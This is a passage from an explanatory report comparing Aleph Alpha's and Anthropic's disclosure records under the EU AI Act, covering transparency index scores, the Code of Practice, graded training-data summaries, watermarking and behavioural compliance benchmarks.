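The final Act resembles CRFM's proposal in several respects, but this is weak evidence that CRFM influenced it. Spain and the Commission had proposed tiers before CRFM did, and CRFM had based its text on the negotiators' existing positions. On public disclosure, the subject of the June study, the negotiators decided against CRFM's position.

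After the negotiations, providers still had to disclose most of the information that CRFM had graded, though usually not to the public. A later analysis, *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act*, counts 31 requirements for developers of foundation models, of which 27 (87 per cent) are disclosures. Only one of these disclosures is to the public. In most cases, providers give the same information to the authorities and to the companies that build on their models.

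Duties to evaluate a model, reduce its risks and secure it against attack apply only to models that pose "systemic risk". By default, these are models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. Using outside estimates, Bommasani and colleagues listed eight models that met this threshold in August 2024, none of them from Aleph Alpha or Anthropic. Anthropic's models may have been absent because of missing data, as Claude had scored 0 for compute in 2023.

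The only specific public duty that remains is to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the data used to train the model. In June 2023, neither Aleph Alpha nor Anthropic had published anything about its training data that earned a point in the study.

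## What the two firms said and disclosed afterwards

Bommasani and colleagues invited all ten providers to respond to their scores. No public reply from Aleph Alpha or Anthropic is known, though either may have replied privately.

Both firms later commented on disclosure in general. Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance* explains why the company signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. In it, Aleph Alpha claims to have "led by example" from the start, with transparent model cards, source-available code and detailed documentation. That claim is hard to reconcile with Luminous's score of 0 for downstream documentation in June 2023.

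In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers the 2025 model Claude 4, Anthropic declined to name the main sources of its licensed data and added that "disclosing licensed data sources does not necessarily make the development more responsible". This argument is reasonable for licensed data, since the companies that sold the licences already know who is using their work. It is much weaker for data collected from the web, because authors and publishers usually can't find out who is using their work unless the developer discloses it.

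### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In October 2023, four months after the study, CRFM launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its training data.

These totals are not comparable with the 5 and 7 points of June 2023. The index's indicators come from research on transparency, not from a draft law, and many cover subjects that the study did not grade, such as the pay of people who produce training data.

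| Edition | Aleph Alpha | Anthropic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Not included | 36 (Claude 2) | 37 |
| May 2024 | 75 (Luminous) | 51 (Claude 3) | 58 |
| December 2025 | Not included | 46 (Claude 4) | 41 |

For the first edition, CRFM again searched for public information itself. Fortune (2023) reported that Claude 2 scored 36, just below the average.

For the second edition of Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers changed their procedure and asked 19 developers to submit reports covering all 100 indicators. Fourteen agreed. The developers could include information they had never published, and CRFM then made the reports public.

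Under this procedure, **Aleph Alpha**'s Luminous scored 75 in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024), tied for second with AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2. Eleven months earlier, both models had been in the bottom three of the CRFM study.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that roughly half of Aleph Alpha's points came from information the company first disclosed in its report. Without that information, Luminous would have scored about 38, close to the average for October 2023. Luminous was already two years old, so Aleph Alpha probably already had much of this information when CRFM graded it in June 2023. The company was evidently willing to release it once it received a list of questions.

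Aleph Alpha, for example, gave the size of its training data as 3.9 terabytes, or 1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while Anthropic did not disclose the figure for Claude 3. Both companies had scored 0 for data sources in June 2023. The rubric gave a point for disclosing the size of each source, so a single total might not have earned it, but the total was a good deal more information than Aleph Alpha had published at the time.

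Luminous was hard to examine despite its high score on the index. Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, recalled that its reviewers had considered listing Luminous. They found plenty of documentation on Aleph Alpha's website but could not locate the model.

By then Aleph Alpha had introduced a successor, Pharia-1, a pair of models with 7 billion parameters each. The 2025 edition of the index did not score the company. Wan and colleagues give no specific reason, but they mention Aleph Alpha as a developer that had dramatically changed its business model. The index therefore does not show whether Aleph Alpha was as forthcoming about its later models as it had been about Luminous.

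**Anthropic** has a longer record. Its score rose from 36 to 51 and then fell to 46, which still put it fourth of 13 companies in 2025. (One passage in the 2025 paper gives 43, but 46 fits the paper's other figures.)

The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the index for 2025. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the revised ones were stricter. Anthropic lost 5 points, while the average fell by 17.

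Anthropic also took less part in the process in 2025. It had prepared its own report in 2024, but this time the index team wrote the first version, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to the effort those companies made. Anthropic might therefore have scored higher if it had written its own.

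Several of the 2025 indicators cover the same ground as the requirements on which Claude did badly in 2023.

| Requirement in the 2023 study | Claude in June 2023 (of 4) | Claude 4 in the 2025 index |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | 0 | Anthropic described how it acquired data but withheld the main public datasets and licensed sources |
| Compute and energy | 0 on each | No points on any of the nine indicators |
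| Risks and mitigations | 1 | Anthropic published evaluations of the risks and of how well its mitigations worked |
| Testing | 0 | Anthropic named outside parties that it had hired to evaluate risks |
| Downstream documentation | 0 | Full points on five indicators for downstream safeguards, including guidance for developers |

Anthropic's disclosures had improved a lot on risks, testing and documentation, but hardly at all on training. Its disclosures for Claude 4 would probably have earned 3 of 4 points for risks and mitigations under the 2023 rubric.

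In June 2023 GPT-4 matched or beat Claude on every requirement. In 2025 Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except those for its terms for rewarding people who report flaws and its policy on deleting users' data. This reversal was partly due to a fall of 14 points in OpenAI's own score in a year.

Only 3 of Anthropic's 46 points came from the 34 indicators on data, computing power and other resources used to build the model. Anthropic repeatedly replied that the information was proprietary and that it was withholding it to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. The withheld information included the size of the training data, which Aleph Alpha had published for Luminous the year before.

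Anthropic lost other points because of vague wording. It wrote that it cleaned its data with several methods "including deduplication and classification". Stanford CRFM gave no point, partly because the word "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete. Anthropic also wrote that it trained on data from users who had opted in, but did not say which of its products the data came from.

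IBM earned all 34 of these points, so a company can disclose this much and stay in business, but IBM is a weak guide to what Anthropic would do voluntarily. IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on training has more to lose by helping its competitors. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

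### The Code of Practice

On 29 July 2025, four days before the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply, Aleph Alpha announced that it would sign the Code of Practice. Providers can use the code to show that they comply with the duties, but signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) adds that Anthropic had already said it would sign.

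Bommasani, who is listed first on the 2023 study, helped write the Code as vice-chair of the working group responsible for its transparency chapter. The Code does not require the kind of public disclosure that earned credit in the study. Providers keep documentation for the authorities and downstream companies, and the Code only encourages them to consider whether they can make some of it public.

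This suited Aleph Alpha, which praised transparency "especially toward downstream providers, modifiers and public authorities" in its statement on the Code. It had proposed much the same audience in its joint statement of October 2023. Aleph Alpha also welcomed lighter obligations for small companies and said the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had invited it to contribute to the drafting.

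Companies that signed the Code, fully or in part, scored 11 points higher on the 2025 index than those that did not. The Code is very unlikely to have caused the difference, because it appeared halfway through the scoring. Wan and colleagues believe it did not affect the scores.

### Training-data summaries

Providers must publish a training-data summary whether or not they have signed the Code. In the Commission's template, they state the broad size of the data, the names of large public datasets, and the web domains from which they collected the most material. Anthropic had called some of this information proprietary in its answers about Claude 4.

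The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has looked for these summaries and graded them for transparency and usefulness. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, 16 of them not yet graded. It also reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026, that the AI Office is investigating compliance, and that providers risk fines.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
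|---|---|---|---|
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| Seven other Claude entries | Anthropic | C | D+ |

Aleph Alpha's summary for Kolibri-1 is one of only two with an A+ for transparency. Its lower grade for usefulness suggests that a very open summary can still give copyright holders limited help enforcing their rights, which is one of AIAL's main concerns.

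Anthropic's grades are poor but not unusual for a large developer. OpenAI's summaries received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Meta's received the same grades as most of Anthropic's. Only three entries in the table have a transparency grade below C.

AIAL complains that the summaries in general are vague and incomplete. A year earlier, CRFM had found similar faults in Anthropic's description of Claude 4's data. A provider can fill in every section of the template with phrases that are accurate but too broad for an author to learn anything from.

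AIAL also lists 46 models that it believes must have a summary but for which it could not find one. Six are Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. All six are older than the Claude models with graded summaries, so Anthropic may have started publishing them late. The missing summaries may also exist, since AIAL says finding summaries is the hardest part of its work and asks readers to send in any it has missed. The list gives the AI Office reason to ask questions, but it does not prove a breach.

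Aleph Alpha has no models on the missing list, but it has only one on the graded list, compared with eight entries for Anthropic. Aleph Alpha's excellent grade is therefore based on a single document.

### Watermarking

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026. A text watermark is typically a slight statistical pattern in word choice that readers do not notice but software can detect.

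This is relevant to the requirement on machine-generated content, the only one where Claude did well in 2023. If Claude's 3 points out of 4 were all for notices within Anthropic's own service, it would have earned the fourth with a publicly documented watermark.

Watermarking also goes beyond disclosure, because Anthropic has to change how the model produces text. The watermark's usefulness depends on whether it survives editing and whether outsiders can check for it, but the rubric measured neither.

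### Tests of model behaviour

Claude has ranked much higher in tests that grade a model's answers. The best known of these based on the AI Act is COMPL-AI, which ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released in 2024. They translated the Act's requirements into technical ones, such as robustness and the absence of bias, and chose benchmarks to measure them. Claude 3 Opus averaged 0.89 out of 1, tied with GPT-4 Turbo for the highest score.

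The result has no legal force. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* describes COMPL-AI as an unofficial framework. A Commission spokesperson, quoted by INSAIT, welcomed it as "a first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements. Claude's score of 0.89 is an average over benchmarks, so it does not mean that Claude met 89 per cent of the Act's requirements.

In 2026, Claude came first of 12 models in LARA, another behavioural test, but scored only about 54 per cent.

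Claude could lead these tests and still come near the bottom of the CRFM study because the two used different evidence. Researchers test a model's behaviour by sending it prompts and grading the replies. They need access to the model, which Anthropic sells, but they do not need to know what data it was trained on or how much energy the training used. CRFM's graders looked for public information on such matters and did not prompt the models.

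A company can have good reasons to do well on tests of its model's behaviour and badly on tests of disclosure. Customers pay for reliable answers, so Anthropic profits from improving Claude's behaviour. It has much less to gain from publishing its training data, and the legal risk is large. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors.
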